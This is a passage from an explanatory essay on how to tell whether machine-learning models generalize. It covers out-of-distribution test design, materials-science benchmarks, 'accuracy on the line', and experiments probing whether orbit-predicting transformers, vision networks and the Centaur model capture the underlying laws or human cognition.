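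The drop occurs because a source that reports both consequences begins to look biased, since even a true hypothesis would rarely produce both. The probability that the source always reports "yes" rises from 0.08 at the start to 0.39 after the first report and 0.67 after the second.

If a learned model passes two very hard tests marked by the same new scoring program, a bug in the program may be a better explanation than an excellent model, because even a sound model would pass each test only a third of the time. An independent scoring program would help more than a third hard test marked by the same program.

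Claveau and Grenier also found that testing a second consequence was the worse choice in 28% of the possible combinations of their parameters when both reports came from one source, and in 18% when the sources were independent. Nobody knows how often real investigations match each combination, so these shares are not probabilities. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb with exceptions.

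They and Claveau also reported that making two sources slightly more independent could weaken the support those sources gave. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, traced this result to the way Claveau had measured partial independence. For some combinations of values, Claveau's formula gives negative probabilities, which are impossible. When Landes replaced the formula with a simpler linear measure, the exceptions in Claveau's model disappeared.

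The thesis still has exceptions after Landes's reply. Those that Bovens and Hartmann found don't depend on partial independence, and neither do the 28% and 18% figures, which compare only the extreme cases. In *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, Osimani and Landes (2023) studied less extreme sources, where even a reliable source makes mistakes and a biased one still carries some information. Exceptions occur there too. According to Landes's summary of that model, they arise when a positive report from a biased source is stronger evidence than one from a reliable source.

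For someone testing a model, this debate mostly confirms the worked example's lesson that a second test is valuable to the extent that it doesn't share the first one's reasons for giving a misleading pass. Two tests that look very different can still share a weakness, such as an artefact or a scoring error.

### Does failure elsewhere refute a narrow model?

A developer might object that none of this applies to a model with a narrow purpose. A network that reads handwritten digits can't read letters, and nobody counts that against it. If its makers never claimed it would work on other tasks, its failure on them doesn't refute any claim they made.

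The objection is correct for performance claims. In Busemeyer and Wang's consumer example, a fifth-degree polynomial fitted to all 500 levels had an error of 0.006, compared with 1.75 for the S-shaped curve. Anyone who will only need predictions within those 500 levels should choose the polynomial, however it behaves beyond them.

A transfer claim is different because it refers to other cases, but failure on a new task counts against it only if the task lies within the range that somebody claimed or that a user needs. Failure at a hospital in Indiana would disprove the claim that a pneumonia detector works in other hospitals, but failure to recognize a broken leg would not.

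A claim about a mechanism partly determines the range of cases in which it should hold. If gravitation keeps the planets in their orbits, it should also act on the oceans, so the tides are a fair test of Newton's theory even if Newton had only set out to explain orbits. Magnetism is not a fair test, since the theory has no consequences for magnetism. Likewise, a model that succeeds because it tracks signs of pneumonia in the lungs should give a similar answer when someone swaps the markers at the edge of the image. If it doesn't, its developers can't dismiss the failure by pointing out that they trained it only on unedited images.

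The calculation in the worked example leads to the same answer. A test can separate M from A only if a model that tracks the mechanism is more likely to pass it than one that does not. If the task requires knowledge the model could not have, or a form of output it could not produce, under either explanation, then it is equally unlikely to pass under both, and failure leaves the odds between M and A unchanged.

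This dispute has arisen over Centaur, a model that predicts people's behaviour in psychology experiments. In a comment on Mayo's blog post *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers describes how *Nature* rejected his team's critique of the model. The editor replied that Centaur's developers had acknowledged that it was not a theory, and that it should not be expected to match people "in extreme situations". That is a good defence of the claim that Centaur predicts behaviour in similar experiments, but it does not support the claim that the model reproduces how people think.

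Developers can protect almost any claim by narrowing it after each failure, but the cases they exclude may be the ones a user cares about. For example, a hospital no longer has a reason to buy a detector if it learns that the detector was meant only for images from two other hospitals.

### From theories and instruments to learned models

Most of this work was not about machine learning. Whewell and Mill argued about scientific theories, and Hitchcock and Sober also discuss how scientists formulate them. Busemeyer and Wang say that complex models, including neural-network models of language development, made better comparisons necessary, but they demonstrated their criterion on formulas with a few parameters.

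The philosophers in the variety-of-evidence debate analysed instruments and other sources of evidence. Landes includes algorithms among these sources, but as providers of data about hypotheses other than how the algorithms themselves work. Applying the philosophers' results to benchmarks therefore requires an analogy between an unreliable instrument and a test that a model can pass by using a shortcut. The analogy is close when the instrument has a constant bias and poor when its output is random.

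Severe testing bears most directly on this question. Bowers and colleagues applied it in 2023 to claims that neural networks recognize objects as people do, and Mayo discussed their argument in her blog post. For such cases she endorses a weak version of her severity requirement, under which data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had practically no chance of exposing the claim's flaws.

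The worked example depends most on the probability that a model using a shortcut would pass a particular new test, and none of these works estimates it. The 0.10 used there is only an illustration. For a real model, researchers would have to estimate this probability, for instance by training models to use a known shortcut and counting how many pass.

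## How is such a test built, and is it really outside the training distribution?

In the worked example, we assumed that a model relying on an artefact would pass the new test only 10% of the time. The rate for a real test depends on what its designers change. They can collect data in another place or at another time, remove whole categories from the training data, alter the inputs, or ask the model to predict a different quantity that follows from the same law.

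### Data from another place or time

Medical researchers use the term "external validation" for a test on data from elsewhere. Ho, Phua and colleagues looked at 40 recent articles from Nature's publisher that involved classifiers and cross-validation, and found no clearly independent dataset in 20 of them (*Extensions of the External Validation for Checking Learned Model Interpretability and Generalizability*, 2020).

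External validation exposes artefacts that belong to one source, such as a hospital's style of left-right marker, but misses those that both sources share, such as chest drains. Testing on later data has the same limit. FMoW-WILDS, a satellite-image benchmark, uses images from 2002 to 2013 for training and images from 2016 to 2018 for testing. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that the later images do not reverse the correlations in the earlier ones, so a model that exploits those correlations could keep much of its score.

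A model can also pass a test on outside data without showing that its chosen features matter. Ho and colleagues describe a study of breast cancer "signatures", sets of genes whose activity predicts how patients will fare. On one large dataset, none of the published signatures beat sets of genes picked at random. Cancer changes the activity of many genes, particularly those involved in growth, so almost any set carries some information. They therefore recommend comparing a model with others built on random features. If those average 92% on the outside data, a score of 90% is no evidence that the chosen genes matter. They also recommend testing on many outside datasets, and report that one 80-gene signature succeeded on all seven new datasets.

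### Whole categories removed before training

Researchers can also make an out-of-distribution test from an existing dataset by removing every example of some category, training on the rest, and testing on what they removed. In materials science, the category might be all compounds that contain magnesium. Biologists have done the same with families of protein shapes.

This design exposes a model that scores well by memorizing near-copies of the test items, which a random split leaves in the training data. It can't expose an artefact present throughout the dataset, because the same laboratory or computer program produced the removed examples too. It also fails if close relatives of the removed examples remain under another label.

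### Inputs altered to break a cue

If researchers suspect that a model relies on a particular cue, they can change the inputs so that the cue no longer predicts the answer. Fokoué simulated a task in which colour matched the class with probability p in training and 1 − p in the test. When p reached 0.98, an ordinary model's accuracy approached 99% in training but fell to 14% on the test. A model that could use only shape stayed near 85% on both. Colour alone would have given 2% on the test, so the ordinary model must have made some use of shape.

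Reversing a cue is more informative than removing it, because a model that follows the reversed cue will score below chance, while one that is only disrupted by the altered inputs will fall towards chance. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports below-chance scores when an artificial cue that had been extremely strong in training was reversed.

A graded test can also help separate the two explanations. In *SpurAudio* (2026), models learned to classify sounds from a few examples. Accuracy fell when a sound's background no longer matched the examples of its own class, and fell further when the background more often matched the examples of a different class. General unfamiliarity would not easily cause the further drop if the recordings were otherwise comparable.

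The test has to change the cue's relation to the label enough to expose a model that relies on the cue. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that models trained on coloured digits stayed accurate where colour kept its usual relation to the label and did badly where that relation was reversed. Adding a training population with the usual relation left a large gap between the best and worst cases, while adding one with the opposite relation greatly reduced the gap. A test in ten hospitals that share an artefact can therefore be less informative than a test in one hospital where the artefact has the opposite relation to the label.

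Altered inputs test only the cue that someone thought to alter. Editing can also leave unnatural traces, so researchers need control edits that change the image about as much without touching the cue. For example, DeGrave and colleagues moved random patches in their X-rays as a control.

### A new quantity from the same law

The test design closest to Whewell's consilience keeps the same system but has the model predict a different quantity that the system's law determines. For example, Newton's law of gravitation determines both a planet's path and the force on it. If a model has learned the law from the paths, it should need only a little further training to predict the forces. Researchers have since developed this idea into an "inductive bias probe".

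This design can expose a model that has learned regularities peculiar to one kind of output, even if nobody knows what they are, but it can't expose an artefact that predicts both quantities. Suppose researchers use a pneumonia detector to predict which patients will need a ventilator. If the hospital with more pneumonia also ventilates more patients, a model that can identify the hospital will do well at both tasks. Busemeyer and Wang warn about highly correlated measurements like these.

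A failure can be hard to interpret because the model usually needs further training or a new output layer before it can answer, and that extra step may have caused the failure.

### Steps of a sound design

A test that is meant to catch a shortcut needs more than unfamiliar data. The following steps combine the lessons of these designs with those of the previous section:

1. State the claim and the range of cases it covers.
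2. Name the artefact that could produce the same success if the claim were false.
3. Choose a change that breaks the artefact's link with the right answer but leaves the real signal intact. According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a test is reliable for this purpose if it reverses the non-causal correlations or weakens them enough.
4. Measure the change. Check how well the artefact alone predicts the answers in the new data, and how close the test cases lie to the training data.
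5. Try the test on one model built to use only the artefact and another that has no access to it. If both pass, the test can't support the claim.
6. Decide how to choose the final model without using the test data.
7. Write down which scores will count as a pass and a failure, then run the test and report every result.

The sixth step is easy to neglect. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a training method for unfamiliar data is incomplete until its inventors say how to select a model. If they select by the test score, the test no longer measures performance on unseen data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) raises a related problem. Many models start from weights already trained on another dataset, and the usual definition of an unseen test population doesn't account for what the model may have learned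 from that dataset.

The earlier colour example shows how to set the thresholds. If colours are random in the test, a shape rule scores 85% and a colour rule 50%. With 1,000 pictures, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a margin of error of at most 4.3 points, so the researchers could announce beforehand that a score above 80% is a pass and one below 55% is a failure. A score in between would suggest that the model uses both cues, and the researchers should also decide in advance whether that is acceptable.

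### Seven hundred tests in materials science

The fourth step, measuring how far the test cases really are from the training data, matters most when researchers define a test by a simple rule. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) examined more than 700 such tests in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*. In most of their analysis, the models predicted a crystal's formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements.

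The researchers used three databases, with about 76,000, 146,000 and one million entries. For each test, they removed all materials that shared one property: a particular element, a row or column of the periodic table, or one of three increasingly broad classes of crystal symmetry. They trained models on the rest and skipped any group with fewer than 200 test cases.

The five models ranged from simple to elaborate. Random forest and XGBoost combine many decision trees. The third was a neural network that used electron density as input. ALIGNN is a neural network that represents a crystal as a graph of atoms and bonds, and LLM-Prop is a language model that takes a written description of each crystal as input.

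Most of the tests were easy. Li and colleagues scored the models by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average. On the 146,000-entry database, ALIGNN scored above 0.95 for 85% of the elements that the researchers left out of training, and XGBoost did so for 68%. The tests that left out a symmetry class were easier still, and ALIGNN scored above 0.95 for all of the narrowest classes. A slight distortion of a cubic crystal puts it in a different symmetry class, so near-copies of the removed crystals can stay in the training data.

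To measure coverage, the team applied UMAP to the lists of numbers a model uses to represent materials. UMAP places the materials on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together. The team then estimated how densely the training materials were packed around each test material, and counted the test material as covered if that density was above a fixed threshold.

| Removed before training | Share of test materials covered |
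|---|---|
| Fifth row of the periodic table | 93% |
| Materials with five or more elements | 92% |
| Magnesium | 76% |
| Oxygen | 13% |
| Hydrogen | 13% |

The second row is relevant to a 2023 claim by Merchant and colleagues that success on materials with five or more elements is an emergent ability of large networks trained only on simpler ones. The training data covered 92% of those materials, so the result is better described as interpolation. For oxygen, by contrast, R² was close to 0 on the uncovered materials and above 0.9 on the few covered ones.

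Coverage depends on how a model represents its inputs. ALIGNN and the tree models describe an element by attributes such as its electronegativity and its place in the periodic table, so an element missing from the training data can fall between elements the models have seen. LLM-Prop treats each element as a separate word. It did worst on most of the missing elements despite a good same-distribution score, and Li and colleagues suggest its representation may be a cause. If they are right, the training data can cover a test for one model but not for another.

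The measure is approximate because a two-dimensional map loses information and the density threshold is a choice. The model still made large errors on some well-covered materials. But the average error fell as the density rose, and the measure identified poorly predicted materials even in tests that the model passed overall.

Adding data and training time steadily reduced errors on materials with five or more elements, as developers often expect, but not on the elements that lay mostly outside the covered region. When the team increased the training set from 10,000 to a million structures without hydrogen, ALIGNN's error on hydrogen compounds rose fivefold, while its same-distribution error kept falling. With little data, the hydrogen errors had centred on zero, but with more data the model increasingly overestimated the energies. Li and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the training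 domain and leave its root cause open.

ALIGNN's predictions in the leave-one-out test still correlated with the true values, at 0.7 for hydrogen compounds and 0.9 for oxygen compounds. That might be enough for a chemist who only wants to rank candidates. The easy tests are useful too, because they show a chemist who needs predictions for magnesium compounds that a model can make them. They support a transfer claim about such compounds, but they are weak evidence about chemistry that differs more deeply from the training data.

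### Test sets that sit near the centre of the data

In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) found an even clearer mismatch between a rule and its effect. They split five materials datasets using 15 rules, such as "contains a halogen" or "has a cubic crystal". For each rule, they used the larger group as the training pool and the smaller one as the "out-of-distribution" set. Combining these splits with four network designs gave 264 usable cases. The average error was higher on the "out-of-distribution" set in only 153 of them, or 58%.

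Several of these test sets, made up of highly symmetrical crystals, had an average chemical composition closer to the training average than a random subsample of the training pool did. Such crystals tend to be near the middle of the data, so the rule selected typical materials. The comparison uses only averages and ignores structure, which the rule was based on, but it shows that a test set labelled "new symmetry class" may not be far from the training data in other respects.

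The effect of a rule also varied with the property. For refractive index, ALIGNN's average error rose from 0.49 to 1.56 when the test set consisted of halogen compounds. The error fell from 0.50 to 0.16 when the test set consisted of materials with the formula typical of perovskites, a large family of crystals. A low error may simply mean that the test values are easy to predict, so error alone isn't enough to tell whether a test set is unfamiliar.

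Yu and colleagues tried 15 automatic detectors of unfamiliar inputs, and the best had an average AUC of 0.531, barely better than guessing. Part of this failure is to be expected if many of the test sets are not really unfamiliar. Some detectors did better where the model's error rose more. But for two of the five properties, a classifier that had seen the correct labels could sometimes separate the two groups when the detectors could not, so the detectors were also missing real differences.

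One response is to choose test cases by a finer measure of similarity. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that splits based on a crystal's overall features can leave arrangements of atoms in the training data that resemble those in the test set. They group materials by the surroundings of individual atoms and hold out one group at a time for testing. For most of their datasets, they also chose the number of groups that produced the largest errors. This makes the tests hard but not necessarily far from the training data, and an artefact may still remain.

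### When both scores rise together

Even a test on clearly different data may add little to a ranking. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, scored each on a same-distribution test and an out-of-distribution test, and plotted one score against the other. In many cases the points lay close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy outside) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy inside) + b

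Here a and b are constants for a given pair of datasets. The function Φ⁻¹, the probit, stretches the ends of the scale, so going from 98% to 99% is about ten times as large a step as going from 50% to 51%. On this scale, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation between models on the recreated ImageNet and 98.4% on the later satellite images. Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same lines as modern networks. Training a model for longer, or on more data, moved it along the line.

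Where such a line holds, models rank the same on both tests, so the second test mainly measures how far their accuracy falls. Someone who only has to choose a model for next year's satellite images can pick the one with the best same-distribution score.

Accuracy on familiar data does not always predict accuracy on new data. In Camelyon17, a benchmark of tissue images from breast cancer patients, the outside test uses images from a hospital absent from the training data. Models that were 95% accurate on images from familiar hospitals were between about 50% (chance) and 95% accurate on images from the new one. Miller and colleagues attribute the shift largely to differences in staining and imaging.

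In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found several real datasets on which models that scored better inside the training distribution did worse outside it. They warn that researchers who keep only the models with the best scores inside the distribution will miss the ones that do best outside it, and will never see the inverse correlation.

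Training conditions also affect how accuracy inside the training distribution relates to accuracy outside it. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports a negative relation for coloured digits when some training labels were wrong and the models fitted those errors. The relation was positive when the labels were clean or training stopped early.

### Why a rising line may be a warning

A rising line may mean that the test never broke the artefact. Suppose several models each follow colour on a share w of the pictures and shape on the rest. Their accuracy on the benchmark from the earlier example is 85 + 10w per cent, so models that use colour more score higher. Their accuracy elsewhere depends on what happens to the colours.

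| Outside population | Accuracy outside (%) | Change for each extra point inside |
|---|---|---|
| Colour matches the class 90% of the time | 85 + 5w | +0.5 |
| Colours assigned at random | 85 − 35w | −3.5 |
| Colour correlation reversed | 85 − 80w | −8 |

In the first population, the points form a perfect rising line, and the model that uses only colour scores highest both inside and outside the training distribution. A researcher who saw only this test would conclude that better benchmark scores lead to better performance elsewhere, and would see no sign of the shortcut.

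In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) generalize this argument. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious cues, and show that a strong positive line should not appear when those conditions hold. They also checked image datasets from two widely used collections, DomainBed and WILDS, and many showed the line (Stanford HAI, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, 2025). This suggests that those datasets can't be used to tell whether a model has avoided spurious cues.

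Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who created DomainBed, had earlier found that carefully run ordinary training did as well as special methods for coping with new populations. This result may not count against the special methods, because if the tests left the cues in place, a method that avoided them had no chance to show its advantage.

A benchmark with a rising line still gives a useful ranking if it contains the shift that users will face, whatever cues the models rely on. The criticism applies when people treat success on it as evidence that a model has no harmful shortcut. The absence of a line doesn't prove that a test has broken a cue, because underspecification or a small test set can also scatter the points. The falling lines in the colour example also depend on the models using colour to different degrees. If they all used it equally, those with better vision could score higher both inside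 and outside the training distribution, even after the colours changed.

Even when outside scores rise with inside scores across a whole test set, the relationship can reverse for some of its cases. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for groups of cases that broke the overall pattern. In some groups, which made up more than half of the test set, models with better inside scores tended to have worse outside scores. A search like this can turn up exceptions by chance, but they report that the cases within a group were related in meaning, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

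*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, when building future benchmarks. A pandemic can change which patients a hospital X-rays and how it treats them, and so break correlations that no researcher had identified. Researchers would still have to check which correlations it broke.

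## What happened when accurate predictors of planets and people were given new tasks?

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict the paths of planets, then tested whether it could predict the forces on them. A foundation model is trained on a broad prediction task and then adapted to many others. The team wanted to know whether a network that could predict orbits, as Kepler could, had also learned the law of force that Newton used to explain them.

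### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

The network was a transformer, the design behind current language models, with 109 million weights. Each training sequence listed the positions of a star and its planets at regular intervals. The team generated ten million of these sequences from Newton's laws, leaving out the weak pull of the planets on one another. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the network predicted the next bin from the earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next word.

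The network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems that were not in the training data. Its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that predicts each planet will stay where it is for predictions one step ahead, and roughly 1,000 times smaller for predictions a hundred steps ahead.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network, which means that they continued its training on a new task. The task was to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its star,

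F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, and r is the distance between them. For the planets of our own solar system, the team supplied the true force at 1% of the points on each orbit. The network's predictions for the other points were poor. A simple lookup method, which had the true positions, velocities and masses and used the two most similar labelled points, predicted the forces well. The labels were therefore sufficient for a method that had the right description of each planet.

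In a larger experiment, the team fine-tuned the network on thousands of simulated systems, then looked for the law behind its predictions using symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The search produced five unrelated formulas from five samples of predictions. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five did not contain the distance. The same search found Newton's law every time from the lookup method's predictions.

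Symbolic regression returns a formula even for numbers that follow no simple rule. The five results are therefore better evidence that the network's predictions followed no simple rule than that the network had learned five different rules.

Missing information about mass doesn't explain the failure. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so even someone who knew Newton's law perfectly couldn't work out the size of the force from the path alone. Vafa and colleagues accounted for this. In the solar-system test, they scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removes the effect of mass. In the larger test, they supplied two true forces from each test system, so only the effect of distance remained to be worked out. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion does reveal the masses. Its predictions gave F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which at least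 falls with distance but is still wrong.

Three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also gave mostly poor predictions in a small version of the test. The prompt listed a planet's positions and ten force values without identifying the values as forces. Text about Newton's law is common in such models' training data, so training on text about a law does not guarantee that a model will apply it to unlabelled numbers.

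### Same state, same prediction

The force test covers only one quantity. Vafa and colleagues also designed the inductive bias probe to measure whether a model generalizes in the right way across many new tasks. A model's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some rules rather than others when it has little data.

The probe depends on the idea of a state, the facts that determine what can happen next. In a board game, the state is the arrangement of the pieces. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same state, and a model that has learned to track the state should treat those sequences alike on any new task that depends only on the state.

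For example, suppose a walker starts at position 1 on a line. The moves "right" (A) and "right, right, left" (B) both end at position 2, while "right, right" (C) ends at position 3. Researchers make up a small task by giving each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune a model on a few labelled examples. They then repeat this with a fresh copy of the model and new random labels. The table shows what two imaginary models might predict for A, B and C, in that order. One tracks the walker's position, and the other uses only the last move.

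| Random task | Tracks position | Uses last move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |

The probe calculates two numbers from predictions like these:

same-state score = P(same prediction | same state)

different-state score = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

The model that tracks position always gives A and B the same answer, so its same-state score is 1. It gives C a different answer from A and B in half of the tasks, so its different-state score is 0.5, the highest we should expect here because random labelling gives two positions the same label half of the time. The model that uses the last move has a same-state score of 0.5 and a different-state score of 0.25. Both scores are necessary because a model that always answered 1 would have a perfect same-state score but a different-state score of 0.

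Vafa and colleagues applied the probe to five network designs, using 100 random tasks with 100 labelled examples each. They rescaled the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Some networks had learned from walks along a line with five positions, and others from 20 million games of Othello. In Othello, two players place pieces on an 8×8 board and turn over the opponent's trapped pieces. The networks' input was only the list of squares played.

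| Network | Line: same state | Line: different states | Othello: same state | Othello: different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

All five networks scored almost perfectly on their original task. Their top prediction was a legal move every time on the line and more than 99% of the time in Othello. But none came close to perfect scores on both measures of the probe. On the line, the probe scores were high with only two positions and fell as the number of positions increased.

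In Othello, a transformer with random starting weights, fine-tuned on the same small tasks, had a same-state score of 0.71 and a different-state score of 0.84. Training on millions of games before fine-tuning left the first score almost unchanged and lowered the second.

### Legal moves instead of boards

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks grouped boards by their legal moves, because the networks were trained to predict the next move and different boards can allow the same moves. Networks fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often got some pieces wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. The probe results also supported this suspicion, as the transformer's different-state score was 0.458 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for pairs with different ones. The other four designs showed the same pattern.

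Grouping boards by legal moves is a shortcut in the sense used earlier. It works for the original task but fails when a new task depends on pieces that don't affect the next move.

The networks had still learned a good deal about the board. When fine-tuned to answer ordinary questions, such as which colour had more pieces, a transformer trained on games got 95.6% right, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. Networks with better probe scores also tended to do better on such questions, although the correlation ranged from 0.46 to 0.97 and the comparison covered only a few networks.

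A low probe score therefore means that a network does not readily generalize by state from a few examples, though it may still have information about the state. The scores also depend on the number of examples. When the team increased the number of Othello examples from 10 to 500, the transformer's same-state score fell from 0.86 to 0.58 and its different-state score rose from 0.36 to 0.85. Comparisons between networks are meaningful only if they use the same fine-tuning procedure.

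### A network that fits ellipses and one that represents forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why the orbit network had failed, and traced the problem to design choices.

Liu and colleagues began with the 7,000 bins. A network starts with a random list of numbers for each bin, so it has to learn from the data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. They took the trained network that Vafa's team had released and tried to recover each bin's coordinate from its list of numbers with a linear formula. The fit was rough, with an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Without an accurate position it is hard to calculate the distance r, let alone 1/r². The network might have stored positions in a form that a linear formula can't recover, which would help explain how it predicted orbits so well.

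In smaller experiments on simple waves, the quality of this map followed the approximate formula

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the amount of training data. Under this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Finer bins can therefore make positions more precise while making it harder for the network to learn how they relate to one another.

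Continuous coordinates avoid the problem because the network receives the position itself. Vafa's team had tried them and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues found that this was probably because small errors build up when a network uses its own predictions as the input for later ones. The errors grew until some of the simulated planets fell into the sun or flew off into space. Liu's team added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network would learn to handle imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates beat bins at every dataset size they tried.

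The improved network still didn't use Newton's approach. Liu and colleagues looked for linear formulas that could recover physical quantities from its internal activity, and found that the result depended on the network's context length, the number of past positions it could use.

| Past positions available | R² for the ellipse's size and shape | R² for force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
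| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

A little mechanics explains the difference. If Δt is a short time step, a planet's next position is approximately

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A network given only two past positions has every term in this formula except the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. To predict well, it has to calculate the acceleration or something equivalent. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along the curve, as Kepler might have done.

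Both networks could predict orbits, but the one with the longer context, which fitted ellipses, was more accurate, probably because noise in any one position matters less when there are many. A leaderboard would therefore have ranked it above the network that represented forces.

### What the failed force test shows

Liu and colleagues got a transformer trained only to predict positions to represent Newtonian forces by changing its inputs and context length, without building the law of gravitation into the network. This undermines one possible conclusion from the original experiment, that such training can't produce that representation.

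But the researchers did use some knowledge of physics when they chose a context of two positions, because they knew that Newton's equations need only the current position and velocity. Oh and Jin's objection to built-in structure applies here in a weaker form, since the researchers supplied part of what the network might have discovered. Vafa and colleagues mention earlier work in which a network recovered the law of gravitation after its designers had built in much more, namely Newton's laws of motion.

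Liu and colleagues also used an easier problem. Their simulations had one planet, a star of fixed mass and a single time interval, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. They inferred the presence of forces from the network's internal activity and did not fine-tune the network to repeat the force test, so it is unknown whether it would have passed.

That test would also help check the fine-tuning step. The lookup method showed that the labels were sufficient, but it was not a transformer and needed no fine-tuning, so its success doesn't show that fine-tuning would have brought out Newton's law in a transformer that had already learned it. If a network known to represent forces also failed, fine-tuning would be a likely cause. The test would also help estimate the chance that a model with the right mechanism passes, which was assumed in the earlier Bayesian example.

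With the training and fine-tuning it received, the original network calculated forces incorrectly, so its accuracy on orbits did not carry over to forces. The cause makes no difference to someone who wanted to use the network for that purpose. It is uncertain why the network failed and whether a differently designed one would do better.

### Vision networks and the arrangement of parts

Planets are a convenient subject because the law governing their motion is known. Nobody has an equally complete theory of how people see or make decisions, so researchers have to test models of people against the results of psychology experiments.

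Many researchers describe deep networks as the best available models of human vision because the networks predict people's errors and the brain's responses to pictures. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, argue that this evidence is weak. Brain-Score, a leading benchmark, gives each network an overall score for how well it predicts such data. The pictures differ in size, position, background and many other ways, so an average score does not reveal which features produced the good predictions.

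They describe an experiment that demonstrates the problem. Researchers put a small patch of pixels in each photograph, at a location that revealed the object's category, and trained a network, which learned to use the patch. They then compared the distances between the network's responses to different pictures with the distances between responses in the visual cortex of monkeys. For some arrangements of the patches, the network matched the monkey data as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did. The experiment shows that a network can match a brain well while using entirely different features. It doesn't show that the top networks on Brain-Score work this way, because the researchers chose these patch arrangements to fit the monkey data.

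Bowers and colleagues prefer experiments that change one feature at a time. One such experiment concerns the relations between an object's parts. In 1996, psychologists taught people to recognize simple objects made of lines, then showed them two kinds of altered object:

- In a relational variant, one line moved from above its neighbour to below it, or the reverse. Few pixels changed.
- In a pixel variant, two lines moved but every line kept its relation to the others. More pixels changed.

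Across five experiments, people often mistook the pixel variants for the original objects but rarely made that mistake with the relational variants. Networks trained on the same objects confused both kinds of variant with the originals. They remained insensitive to the relations even after the researchers explicitly trained them on such relations.

*Human Shape Representations Are Not an Emergent Property of Learning to Classify Objects* (Malhotra, Dujmović and colleagues, 2023), the published study of the networks, reports a similar contrast when the team precisely controlled how much each object changed. The number of altered relations best predicted people's responses, whereas the networks were equally sensitive to all changes. Even training the networks on categories distinguished only by the relations did not make them more sensitive to relations in general.

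These results are strong evidence that the tested networks don't recognize objects as people do, because people pass the test easily and a network that relied on similar relations should too. They provide little evidence about how accurately the networks classify photographs.

Other kinds of training may narrow the gap. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* reports that convolutional networks can learn spatial relations. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* describes models trained on sequences of views together with information about the viewer's movement. They matched people at judging three-dimensional shapes without training on that task, and also predicted people's errors and reaction times. This result is closer to consilience than another high score on photographs would be, but the task differed from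 those in the relational experiments, so it doesn't show that the models also treat changed relations as people do.

### Centaur and its 160 experiments

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach from vision to behaviour in general. It introduces Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on Psych-101. This dataset contains more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, all written out as text. Given an experiment's instructions and a participant's earlier choices, Centaur assigns a probability to each possible next choice.

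Binz and colleagues kept 10% of the participants out of training and scored Centaur on them by its negative log-likelihood. This is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the choice the person made, so lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, while cognitive models built for particular experiments scored 0.56. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64% and 57% for the person's choice. They report that Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment. Centaur's critics give the count as 159 out of 160, although the 14 cognitive models covered most but not all of the experiments.

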